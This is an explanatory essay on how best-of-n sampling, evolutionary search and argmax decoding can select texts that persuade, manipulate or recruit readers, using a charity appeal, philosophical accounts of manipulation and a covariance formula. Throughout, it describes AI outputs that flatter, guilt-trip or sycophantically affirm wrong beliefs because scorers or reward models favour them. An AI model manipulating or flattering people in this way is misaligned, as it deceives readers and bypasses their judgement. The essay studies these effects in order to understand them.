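# How selecting outputs by score can produce texts that persuade, manipulate or recruit people

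## Search procedures, scorers and readers

Selection by score is a common way to get better text or images from a computer. A program generates several candidates, a scorer gives each one a number, and the program returns the candidate with the highest score. Developers use the method to choose a chatbot's reply from several drafts, to improve computer code over many rounds of revision, and to refine the instructions they give to language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time.

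The search procedure has no aims, and its last step is to compare scores. But people often read its outputs. A text can persuade readers by giving reasons they can inspect and reject, or manipulate them by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. It can also recruit them by leading them to act in its favour, for example by copying it or passing it on. Selection by score may favour texts with these effects even when nobody asked for them and no part of the system planned them.

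### The charity appeal

Suppose a charity wants to raise money to rebuild a school after a flood. A staff member asks a language model for an appeal, and it writes 16 versions. A second model, trained to predict which of two texts people will prefer, scores each version. The software keeps the highest-scoring version, and the charity emails it to 20,000 supporters.

The case is invented but ordinary. Amar reports in *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down* that 40% of charities use AI to create content such as posts, images and video. Drawing 16 candidates is ordinary too. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers had language models write 16 responses to each prompt, then used each of 20 scoring models to select the response it scored highest.

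The system has four parts. The language model is the generator, which produces candidates. The second model is the scorer, and "keep the highest" is the selection rule. The supporters are the readers, the people who see the chosen output and whose own reactions were not part of its score. In other systems, the generator can be a rule that changes one word at random, and the scorer can be a program that runs tests, a person with a rating form, or a measured reaction such as the number of clicks.

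The charity wants its appeal to influence people, but it did not decide what kind of influence to use. One of the 16 drafts may set out what the repairs cost, while another hints that the supporter will be to blame if the children have no school by winter. If the draft that hints at blame scores higher, it goes to 20,000 people.

### Three procedures

The charity's software uses best-of-n sampling, with n equal to 16:

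1. Draw n candidates from the generator, all for the same prompt.
2. Score each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, write the last step as an arg max, the standard notation for "whichever candidate makes this quantity largest":

y* = arg max r(x, yᵢ), over i = 1, …, n

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th candidate and r is the scorer. The draws are independent, so no draft depends on another's score, and a server can produce all 16 at once. The procedure does not change the generator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual n between 4 and 64. A larger n increases search strength, meaning how far selection moves the output from what the generator would ordinarily produce. The selection rule uses only the n scores, without the reasons for them or any information about the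 supporters.

Evolutionary search proceeds in rounds, and the scores from one round shape the candidates in the next:

1. Start with a population of candidates, such as the charity's 16 drafts.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Keep the best few as parents.
4. Vary the parents to make new candidates, by altering one or combining several.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the best candidate found.

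The variation step can be a mechanical rule, such as random mutation. In the systems that *PathWise* (2026) describes, a language model produces the variations, while scoring and record-keeping happen outside the model. Researchers have applied this scheme to ordinary prose as well as code. In each round, according to *EvoX* (2026), the language model receives one or more parents, an instruction on how to change them, and sometimes a few other candidates as inspiration. The scorer can also be a language model, like the judge model in *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025). There, the best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation so that good drafts are not lost.

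This procedure gives the generator more information than best-of-n sampling does, because the generator works from outputs selected in earlier rounds. In EvoX, the evaluator also returns logs and other feedback with the score. After ten rounds, the charity could have an appeal that its language model would almost never have written from the original request. The supporters are still not involved until they receive the email.

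Argmax decoding uses the language model's own probabilities as the score, so it needs no separate scorer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary sampling draws the next token in proportion to these probabilities, so one request can yield 16 different drafts. Argmax decoding instead returns the text to which the model assigns the highest probability.

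Finding that text exactly would mean computing the probability of every possible sequence, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an appeal of 200 tokens, the number of sequences has about 940 digits. Practical systems approximate, most simply by greedy decoding:

1. Compute the probability of every possible next token.
2. Append the most probable one.
3. Repeat until the text is complete.

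Greedy decoding never revises a token, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "Last" 0.4. If the best continuation of "Dear" has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of "Last" has probability 0.9, the whole texts have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "Dear" and ends with the less probable text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) names this early pruning of alternatives as the method's main weakness. Beam search reduces the problem by carrying several partial texts forward. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers had largely stopped using it for conversation and creative writing by 2026.

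Argmax decoding uses only what the language model learned in training. Nobody rates the finished appeal, and the calculation uses no measurements of the supporters.

### How a reward model gets its scores

The charity's scorer is a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences or reactions. The training data are usually comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons are used because people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

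Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which every response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. The scores rank responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2.1 for the flood appeal and 1.4 for a thank-you letter does not mean the appeal is better written. To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and attach one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to make the raters' choices as probable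 as possible.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, point out that preference labels show which response raters chose but not why, so a reward model can reproduce undesirable tendencies in the judgements without revealing what drives them. Suppose raters usually pick the warmer of two replies. Warmth then helps predict their choices, so training will tend to raise the scores of warm texts, whether the raters cared about warmth or the warmer replies happened to be more accurate. Length is a documented case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters choose the longer response disproportionately often, which gives a reward model a statistical basis for treating length as a sign of quality.

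The basic Bradley-Terry model treats all raters as sharing one set of preferences, but Liu and colleagues stress that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three well-known preference datasets and argue that a measured preference depends on who is asked, what examples they see and what they have to judge. In one dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In another, users of a public website voted for whichever reply they liked. A claim such as "raters reward flattery" is too general for such data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) checks whose views a reward model reflects by using the model to score each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, converting the scores into percentages, and comparing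 those with the answers that different demographic groups gave.

The people whose preferences were used to train the charity's reward model may have compared only chatbot answers about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and may never have judged a fundraising letter. Their preferences still determine which letter the supporters get. Liu and colleagues write the true value of a response as the predicted reward plus an error. The selection rule uses only the predicted reward, so it will select a high-scoring draft however large the error is.

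### Black-box and non-agentic search

A search is black-box when it works only from the scores of candidates, without access to how the scorer or the reader works inside. The idea comes from optimisation theory. In *Lectures on optimization* (2026), an algorithm sends queries to an "oracle" and learns about the function it is optimising only from the replies, which can include derivatives that show what small change would raise the score. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) uses a narrower sense that fits the charity's software, in which derivatives are unavailable and the search has only a list of past candidates and their scores. Greedy decoding is a partial exception because it reads a probability for every possible next token instead of submitting finished texts, but it is as black-box as the other two methods with respect to the reader.

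Non-agentic search ranks outputs without representing or pursuing any consequence of releasing them. A black-box search can still be agentic. The same paper on optimisation contrasts fixed procedures, such as random and evolutionary search, with language-model agents that study past scores and work out what to try next.

This procedure differs from planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and planning as reasoning aimed at predicting which sequence of actions will succeed best. A planning system working for the charity would have a model of the supporters. It would predict how many of them would give in response to each draft, and perhaps how many would unsubscribe, then choose a draft based on those predictions. It could use the same 16 drafts and the same arg max, and would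 differ only in maximising a forecast of the email's effects rather than a prediction of which text raters prefer.

The essay *Selection vs Control* makes a related distinction. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep only one. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world, and every decision along it counts. Chess programs combine the two by searching through possible moves in order to play one real game, and this combination looks most like an agent. Best-of-n sampling searches through possible outputs but does not use that search to steer a single course of action.

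*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change how it acts once its actions had different effects. If supporters grew tired of guilt and guilt-laden appeals started to lose money, a planner that learned of the change would choose another draft. The charity's software would keep choosing the same one because its reward model had not changed, so it fails the test.

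Whether the system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. Kenton and colleagues observe that a thermostat is not an agent by their definition, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have built it differently for a different heater. Similarly, if the charity's staff replace the reward model when donations fall, staff and software together adapt. An evolutionary search that uses measured donations as its score is harder to classify. A change in how people respond would change what the search returns, so the loop as a whole comes close to meeting the definition, even if no part of it represents a donor. The label also covers only the ranking. A language model that has read thousands of fundraising letters may well take a donor's feelings into account when it writes a draft, and the search will then rank that draft like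 any other.

Real systems also mix searching with training. Developers often train the generator on the winners of a best-of-n search, then repeat the cycle; The Hitchhiker's Guide says that many production models are made this way. Gaebler and colleagues ran one such cycle, fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sampled four chains of reasoning per question, filtered them for correct answers and other criteria, and retrained an earlier version of its model on those that remained. Evolutionary search can serve the same purpose, and *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses it both in training and when the finished model answers questions. Past selection can therefore influence a text that was not itself selected. If the charity's language model had been trained on the winners of earlier searches,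 even a single unscored draft would carry some of the old scorer's preferences.

When does a search that only ranks outputs by score end up choosing ones that influence the people who read them?

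## What it means for an output to act on people beyond its scorer

Nearly every text has some effect on its readers, so measuring the effect of selection requires comparing the selected text with an unscored draft. Suppose that in a week with no email, 5 of every 1,000 supporters give money to the charity. After an email containing one unscored draft, 20 in 1,000 give on average, and after an email containing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, 26 do. The selected draft brings in 21 more donors per 1,000 than no email, but an unscored draft would have brought in 15 of those, so selection accounts for only 6.

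Those 6 donors are an instance of the phenomenon. An output chosen for its score changes the beliefs, feelings or actions of readers more than an unselected output would, although the readers' own reactions did not enter the score. Let I(y) stand for the influence of an output y on a reader, such as the probability that a supporter gives after reading it. If y* is the output that the search returns, and y is an ordinary output from the same generator for the same prompt, the condition is

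E[I(y*)] > E[I(y)]

where E means the average over many runs. A single unscored draft may happen to be very moving and a single winner may fall flat, so one comparison settles little.

For best-of-n sampling, the unselected output is one draft from the generator, and for argmax decoding it is an ordinary sample from the same model. In evolutionary search, ten rounds of mutation will change a text even without a scorer, so a fair comparison is a text from the same ten rounds with parents picked at random.

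Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review other baselines. One compares people with how they were before they encountered the system. This implies that any significant change is harmful, although people also change without being manipulated, and often for the better. Another estimates how they would have changed without the system. The comparison with an unselected output is narrower. It removes only the scoring, so it doesn't count any influence the generator already has. Carroll and colleagues note that language models seem to learn manipulative ways of writing from human text. If every draft from the charity's model hints at blame, the hint does not come from the search.

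### How influence and score can be connected

Sometimes the score measures influence directly. The charity could send each of its 16 drafts to a different 50 supporters, then send the one that brought in the most donations to the remaining 19,200. The 800 people in the trial are part of the scorer, and the 19,200 are readers.

Influence can also raise the score when nobody asked for it. Suppose the charity has its staff rate the drafts for clarity. A draft that makes a rater feel admired or guilty may get a better mark, although those feelings have nothing to do with clarity.

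Influence may instead only correlate with what the scorer rewards. If a program gives higher scores to drafts with short sentences, and such drafts also tend to be more moving, the winner will usually be more moving than the average draft, even though no one's reaction affected the scores.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew a distinction in 1984 that separates this last case from the other two. He illustrated it with a child's toy, which *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes in detail. The toy is a cylinder with three levels, divided by two layers with holes, and the holes in the upper layer are larger. The child puts in small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones, then shakes the toy. All the red balls end up at the bottom. This is selection *of* red balls and selection *of* small balls, since the balls at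 the bottom are both. But it is selection *for* smallness only, because size got them through the holes and colour made no difference.

In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection for a trait, which occurs when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, from selection of a trait, which occurs when organisms with the trait are fitter on average, whatever the cause. In a search, the score takes the place of fitness. If a rater gives a draft a higher clarity rating because it makes the rater feel admired, there is selection for influence on that rater. If a program rewards short sentences, and moving drafts tend to have shorter sentences, there is only selection of moving drafts.

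Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, argues that a mindless process can favour one of two properties that always occur together, because the difference between them is causal and does not require a mind to draw it. He is replying to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued in 2010 that natural selection cannot do this. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make thumping noises, so any process that keeps creatures with hearts keeps both traits. But an experimenter could muffle the noise or stop the pumping, leaving the other unchanged, and see which change affects survival.

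The same experiment is much easier with texts. Someone can remove the hint of blame from the winning appeal, change as little else as possible, and score it again. If the score falls, the search selected for the hint, and if it stays the same, the hint came along with something else the search selected for.

A further objection is that the same selection can be described at different levels. If donations supply the score, the search could be said to select for hinting at blame or for raising money. Goode and Griffiths, whose argument Artiga reconstructs, hold that both descriptions can be true. They say a polar bear's coat evolved both because it was warm and because it helped the bear to survive, and that it is a mistake to treat these as competing explanations. Artiga answers that the test breaks down only where one property entails the other, as being red entails being coloured. A coat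 can be warm without helping its owner, so it makes sense to ask which of the two properties was selected for.

A hint of blame can likewise fail to move a reader. If it had failed to do so in the charity's trial, the draft would not have won. The draft would still have won if a fixed reward model had been the scorer, because the wording would be the same. The reward model therefore selects for the wording, which is linked to influence through the people whose choices trained the model.

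### Four kinds of scorer

Scorers differ in how much information about people goes into their scores, and this difference is a rough guide to how the texts a search selects will affect readers.

Selecting outputs by a measured human reaction, such as clicks, donations or viewing time, gives the strongest reason to expect an effect on people beyond the scorer. That reaction should rise among readers who resemble the people in the trial, by whatever means works. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, which maximises engagement by drawing people into a long video series that they keep watching because of the time they have already spent. Reactions that nobody measured may not change at all, and small trials are noisy. If 2% of supporters give, a draft sent to 50 people brings in about one donation, so the winning draft's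 lead in the charity's trial would be mostly luck.

When a person scores the outputs, an output's influence on that person affects selection only if it changes the rating. If raters have to pick the most moving appeal, their ratings come close to measuring their own emotional reactions. If they have to judge accuracy, they may still respond to a confident tone, but they may also notice a guilt trip and mark it down. Selection can then reduce the kinds of influence that raters recognise and dislike, while favouring those that they enjoy or fail to notice. Raters are also in a different position from readers, since a charity's staff who rate an appeal are not being asked for their own money.

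A model of human judgement, such as a reward model, gives high scores to wording that resembles what past raters preferred, so the search can proceed without influencing anyone. Carroll and colleagues analyse incentives with causal diagrams, in which a system has an incentive to influence someone if a path runs from its action through that person to its reward. If a fixed reward model supplies the score, a diagram of the search alone has no such path. People affect the score earlier, through the preference data, and Carroll and colleagues stress that understanding a system's incentives requires examining the whole training set-up. The winning outputs should have features that past raters rewarded, along with features that the model overrates by mistake and that may not affect any reader. The outputs will affect readers only if the model has learned the raters' preferences and its scores also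 predict how new people respond. This second condition is called transfer.

The last kind of scorer is an automatic checker, with no person judging the output. Examples are a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer, and a proof checker, which verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Selecting by such a checker's score can change how much outputs influence people only as a side effect of selecting for what the checker rewards, and that influence may fall as easily as rise. People write the tests, and a generator may add persuasive comments to its code, but the comments don't affect the score. If a system adds a reward model's score to the checker's, the judgments of past raters affect selection again, because the reward model was trained on them.

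In all four cases, the size of the rise depends on how closely score and influence vary together, which a covariance formula makes exact.

### Persuasion, manipulation and recruitment

A rise in influence may be welcome or alarming, depending on how the selected text moves people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people get reasons they can inspect. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, deliberately counts deception and manipulation as forms of persuasion. This broader definition suits the question of how far AI systems can move people by any means, but it would hide the difference between the draft that sets out repair costs and the one that hints at blame.

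Many definitions of manipulation depend on whether people are aware of the influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, in contrast to honest argument that leads them to endorse their new beliefs. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that guilt trips fit awkwardly with this approach. A supporter who reads that the children will have no school by winter can see that the sentence is meant to induce guilt.

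The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) sorts philosophical accounts of manipulation into three main groups: manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as tricking people into faulty beliefs or emotions, and as applying pressure short of coercion. The trickery account fits the charity's draft well, since the supporter did not cause the flood and the guilt is out of proportion. It fits nagging less well, since nagging need not involve a false belief. Some philosophers conclude that no single definition can cover every case.

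Deception and bypassed judgement are more workable tests of manipulation than emotion alone. Graphic warnings about texting while driving work on people's feelings, but few would call them manipulative. Pressure also counts as manipulation when it gets people to act against what they themselves think best. Robert Noggle uses this idea to class both nagging and trickery as manipulation in a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses.

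Recruitment differs from persuasion and manipulation because it concerns what readers do for the output, which may include producing more texts like it. A notice that explains why neighbours should boil their water and asks people to pass it on recruits by persuasion, while a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain does so by manipulation. Either can reach people the search's operator never contacted.

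### Whether manipulation requires an intention

If manipulation is defined by its effects, a search can produce a manipulative text without anyone intending to manipulate. Many philosophers would object. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, and Carroll and colleagues quote a version that also requires the influence to be intentional. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise reserves the word for "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" someone's capacity to reason. In the related debate about deception by AI, Thormann (2026) argues that definitions based on behaviour alone have crucial shortcomings.

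The main reason to define manipulation as intentional is that too much would count as manipulation otherwise. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and a desire to get drunk overwhelms him. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him.

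Those who reject the requirement often begin with people who manipulate without a plan. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do something while being reckless about the means. These examples widen what counts as manipulation, but not enough to include a ranking procedure, because Joan has a mind and Baron's manipulator wants something from another person.

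The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps those that increase a chosen behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm scores each version by a measured human reaction. One can say that manipulation requires no state of mind, or that it does and the algorithm therefore cannot manipulate. Intermediate positions hold that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that it manipulates if its designer took too little care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) also considers the designer's role. It argues that the designer's intention can substitute for the machine's, and suggests that foreseeable harm might replace intention as the test, as it does in the law of negligence. The paper concedes that this approach is harder to apply when a system acts independently of its designer.

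Two technical definitions of intention can be applied to the search itself. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. They also report a stricter test by Hal Ashton, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Best-of-n sampling scored by clicks arguably meets three of these conditions, because it has n alternatives, receives the click counts, and gets a higher score for more clicks. It does not meet the foresight condition, because it only compares counts from a trial that has already happened.

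The Cardiff University essay proposes a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention but still excludes Daniel's stranger. Under this definition, a behaviour is manipulation if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour occurs. The essay imagines an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest interesting videos, scored by viewing time and clicks on advertisements. The engineer doesn't expect it, but the algorithm ends up showing people propaganda for insurrection alongside advertisements for guns, and even viewers who are repelled keep watching. The propaganda is on the screen because it holds people's attention, whereas the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel is not the reason it looks the way it does.

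The proposal requires that an output be selected because of its influence on people, which Sober calls "selection for" that influence. A search scored by clicks can meet this requirement, unlike one scored by a proof checker. A reward model falls in between, since it may score a manipulative phrase highly because the phrase affected raters who judged other texts long before.

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation by function rather than intention. For Klenk, an influence is manipulative if it serves to affect people and the aim of revealing reasons to them does not explain the choice of means. Klenk borrows Moti Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win elections, and holds that this politician still manipulates. By the same reasoning, the charity's search would seem to be manipulative even if the draft about repair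 costs won, because the search would have chosen it for its score. Klenk admits that the view risks applying the label too broadly to generative AI systems.

The requirement of intention matters most for blame, where it is reasonable to ask what the charity's staff meant or should have foreseen. It helps little in predicting which texts will reach readers. The condition in the Cardiff essay has an advantage there because someone can test it by rewriting the text and running the scorer again. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) goes further and defines both terms only by their effect. It counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and as deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions.

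### Hard cases

Suppose the head of a department reads 16 machine-written summaries of a critical review and keeps the most flattering one. The department head is the scorer, so their pleasure at being flattered doesn't count as an effect on a reader. The board members who receive the summary next do count as readers. If it gives them a better opinion of the department than a randomly chosen summary would have, the case meets the definition, and if that opinion is false, the summary has manipulated them. The summary may not improve their opinion, because praise that pleases the department head can embarrass other people. If a reward model had chosen the summary, the department head would have been a reader too.

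Suppose a program alters random pixels in a picture and keeps each change that raises the score, until the picture appears to rotate. If volunteers rated the apparent motion, the score measured the influence, and new viewers will probably see the motion too because people's visual systems are much alike. If the score measured only contrast, the illusion arose by accident. A viewer who knows that the picture is printed on paper sees it turn without believing that it turns. The definition covers beliefs, feelings and actions, so seeing the motion does not qualify by itself, but being surprised by it or showing the picture to a friend would. Although the illusion bypasses viewers' judgement, it manipulates them only if it changes what they believe or do.

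An accurate but one-sided leaflet is harder to classify as persuasion or manipulation. For example, a council wants to tell residents about a planned road. A fact-checker discards every draft that contains a false statement, and a reward model ranks the rest. The top-ranked draft describes the shorter journeys but leaves out the noise. It looks like persuasion because residents can inspect each reason it gives, but that doesn't show them what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that even purely factual material might manipulate people through the choice of facts.

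The council could answer that every leaflet omits something. The encyclopedia uses the example of a crowded subway car to answer a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Nobody at the council pushed anyone on purpose, but the leaflet can still be compared with unselected ones. Random drafts would omit different things, so one can check whether the ranking favoured omissions that help the case for the road. On a natural reading of Tarsney's test, the leaflet is manipulative if residents who had also read about the noise would have decided differently. This is hard to apply because someone has to judge what well-informed residents would choose, and critics can easily mistake a choice they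 dislike for a manipulated one.

Finally, suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate proofs of a theorem and a proof checker accepts three. A mathematician reads one of them, comes to believe the theorem and finds the proof beautiful. The new belief meets the definition, since an unselected candidate would almost certainly have contained an error and failed to convince a careful reader. This is persuasion, because the reader can inspect every step. Short proofs may also pass more often, since they have fewer places to go wrong. If mathematicians also find short proofs beautiful, the accepted proofs will be more beautiful on average than the rejected ones. But the checker would have accepted a long-winded version of the same argument just as readily, so it selected beautiful proofs without selecting for beauty.

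## Which properties of an output selection amplifies

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an exact formula for how best-of-n sampling changes any property of the output. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to write replies that a reward model scores highly. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm users' beliefs even when they are wrong, but the formula applies equally to other properties, such as a hint of blame in a charity appeal.

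### The covariance formula

Let g be any property of a text that can be written as a number. It could be 1 for drafts that hint at blame and 0 for the rest, or a word count, or the influence I(y) defined earlier. Then

E[g(y*)] − E[g(y)] = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

The left side is the average of g among winners minus its average among ordinary outputs. On the right, n is the number of candidates and U is a candidate's score quantile, the share of the generator's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. A candidate that scores at least as well as 90% of those outputs has U = 0.9. Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and zero when they are unrelated.

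The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose the first of the n drafts is a particular text y. It wins if the other n − 1 drafts all score lower. Each does so with probability U(y), and the draws are independent, so y wins with probability U(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The same holds for each of the n positions in which y could have appeared. Selection therefore multiplies the ordinary probability of y by

w(y) = n × U(y)ⁿ⁻¹

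The average of g among winners is then n × E[g × Uⁿ⁻¹]. Since the search always returns exactly one text, the multipliers must average 1, so n × E[Uⁿ⁻¹] = 1. Subtracting E[g] is therefore the same as subtracting n × E[g] × E[Uⁿ⁻¹], and the difference is

n × (E[g × Uⁿ⁻¹] − E[g] × E[Uⁿ⁻¹]) = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

The proof assumes that no two candidates tie for first place. A program that only passes or fails each candidate produces many ties, but adding a tiny random number to every score breaks the ties, so the result still holds.

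With the charity's 16 drafts, the multiplier is 16 for the best text the model could write, about 3.3 for one at the 90th percentile, and 1/2,048 for one in the middle. It equals 1 at about the 83rd percentile, so selection makes roughly the top sixth of possible drafts more likely and the rest less likely.

A property therefore becomes more common only if it is over-represented among top scorers. For a yes-or-no property, the average of Uⁿ⁻¹ must be higher among candidates with it than among those without it. With 16 drafts, the property's distribution in the lower half of the ranking hardly matters. The size of a winner's lead does not matter either, because the formula uses only ranks.

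The covariance also doesn't show why a text ranked high. A property can covary with rank because it raises the rank (selection for the property) or because it occurs alongside something else that does (selection of the property). Telling these apart still takes an experiment that edits the text.

### Two worked examples

Suppose 1% of the drafts a model writes are manipulative. In the first case, they are spread evenly over the top 5% of scores, so one in five drafts in that band is manipulative. The winner comes from the band unless all n drafts miss it, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. The share of manipulative winners is

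0.2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

In the second case, the manipulative drafts fill the top 1% of scores. A manipulative draft then wins whenever at least one of the n candidates falls in that band, so the share is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Candidates (n) | Spread over the top 5% | Filling the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% |
| 16 | 11% | 15% |
| 64 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 20% | nearly 100% |

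The first share never exceeds 20%, because four out of five drafts in the top band are honest no matter how many candidates (n) the software draws. The second share has no such limit. If the manipulative drafts were spread evenly across all scores, their share would stay at 1% for every n.

The two cases are hard to tell apart at small n. A charity that checked a few dozen winners at n = 16 would find several manipulative ones in either case, and could not use them to predict what would happen at n = 100.

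### Why an average tilt can mislead

The simplest way to measure how much a scorer favors a property is to compare the average scores of outputs with and without it. When a few outputs score exceptionally high, this comparison can be wrong about whether the scorer favors or disfavors the property.

Suppose 10% of drafts are manipulative. Nine in ten of these are clumsy and score below every honest draft, while the rest are skilful and score above every honest draft. If the skilful drafts score only slightly higher than honest ones, manipulative drafts score much worse on average. Choosing the higher-scoring of two drafts reduces the manipulative share from 10% to about 3%, so someone who tested the scorer on pairs would conclude that it protects readers. But the skilful drafts make up the top 1% of all drafts, so the manipulative share rises to 15% when choosing from 16 drafts and 63% when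 choosing from 100.

Rare high-scoring outputs can also benefit the reader. Shapira and colleagues construct an example for RLHF, where a text's weight grows exponentially with its score, so the size of the difference between scores does matter. Every undesirable response scores 1, while the others usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher than 1. As optimisation gets stronger, it shifts from favouring the undesirable responses to favouring the others, because the rare high scores gain the most weight.

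Ordinary sampling can easily miss such candidates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reports a test in which a language model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. A second model, instructed to reward agreement, judged the replies. Shifting the first model's answers towards those the judge preferred raised the error rate to 37.7%. Yet the unshifted model seldom gave the wrong answers that the judge overvalued. Collecting the 116 answers that the researchers needed to label took more than 14,000 ordinary draws, compared with 450 using the paper's proposed sampling method. An average tilt estimated from a few hundred ordinary outputs could easily leave out the ones that strong selection will find.

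### Why the candidates have to differ

If a share p of candidates has a yes-or-no property, the formula becomes

change in share = n × p × (1 − p) × (average Uⁿ⁻¹ with the property − average Uⁿ⁻¹ without it)

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when half the candidates have the property, and zero when all or none do. Shapira and colleagues note that selection will barely amplify sycophancy in a model that is confident of an answer whatever the user believes, because nearly all its candidates give the same answer.

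Selection can only amplify a property that some of the sampled outputs already have, and this applies to good properties too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) told a model to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 replies to each one. They then selected replies with an idealised scorer that always ranked truthful replies highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about a quarter of the selected replies were still sycophantic. In those cases none of the 4,096 replies was truthful, because the scorer would have selected one that was.

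However, selection can still greatly amplify a property that is rare but not absent. In the second worked example, p × (1 − p) is only about 0.01, yet the manipulative share reaches 63% at n = 100. Low variation limits amplification only while n is small compared with 1/p.

When influence is measured on a scale, selection can't produce a text more influential than the best draft. If all the charity's drafts would bring in between 19 and 21 donors per 1,000 supporters, selection can add at most two donors per 1,000. Evolutionary search is less constrained because later rounds add new candidates.

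### How rater bias becomes tilt

The formula takes the scores as given. When a reward model supplies them, any tendency to favor a property comes mainly from the human choices used to train the model. Shapira and colleagues trace this connection through mixed pairs, in which a rater compares a reply that has the property with one that lacks it.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters pick an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4 and the agreeing reply scores about 0.41 higher. The average of these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply equals the difference in average score between the two types. This holds exactly if the raters' choices fit the model and there are enough data to learn them. If the fit is poor, agreeing replies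 still score higher on average as long as the raters' bias towards agreement is large compared with the errors in the fit.

One kind of reply can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 73% of the time, which is a score lead of about 1 in log-odds. The tenth is so absurd that it wins only once in 100,000 comparisons, a deficit of about 11.5. Agreement wins about two thirds of all comparisons, but its average lead is 0.9 − 1.15, or −0.25. Best-of-n sampling would still amplify agreement, because most agreeing replies outrank the corrections and the absurd ones almost never win.

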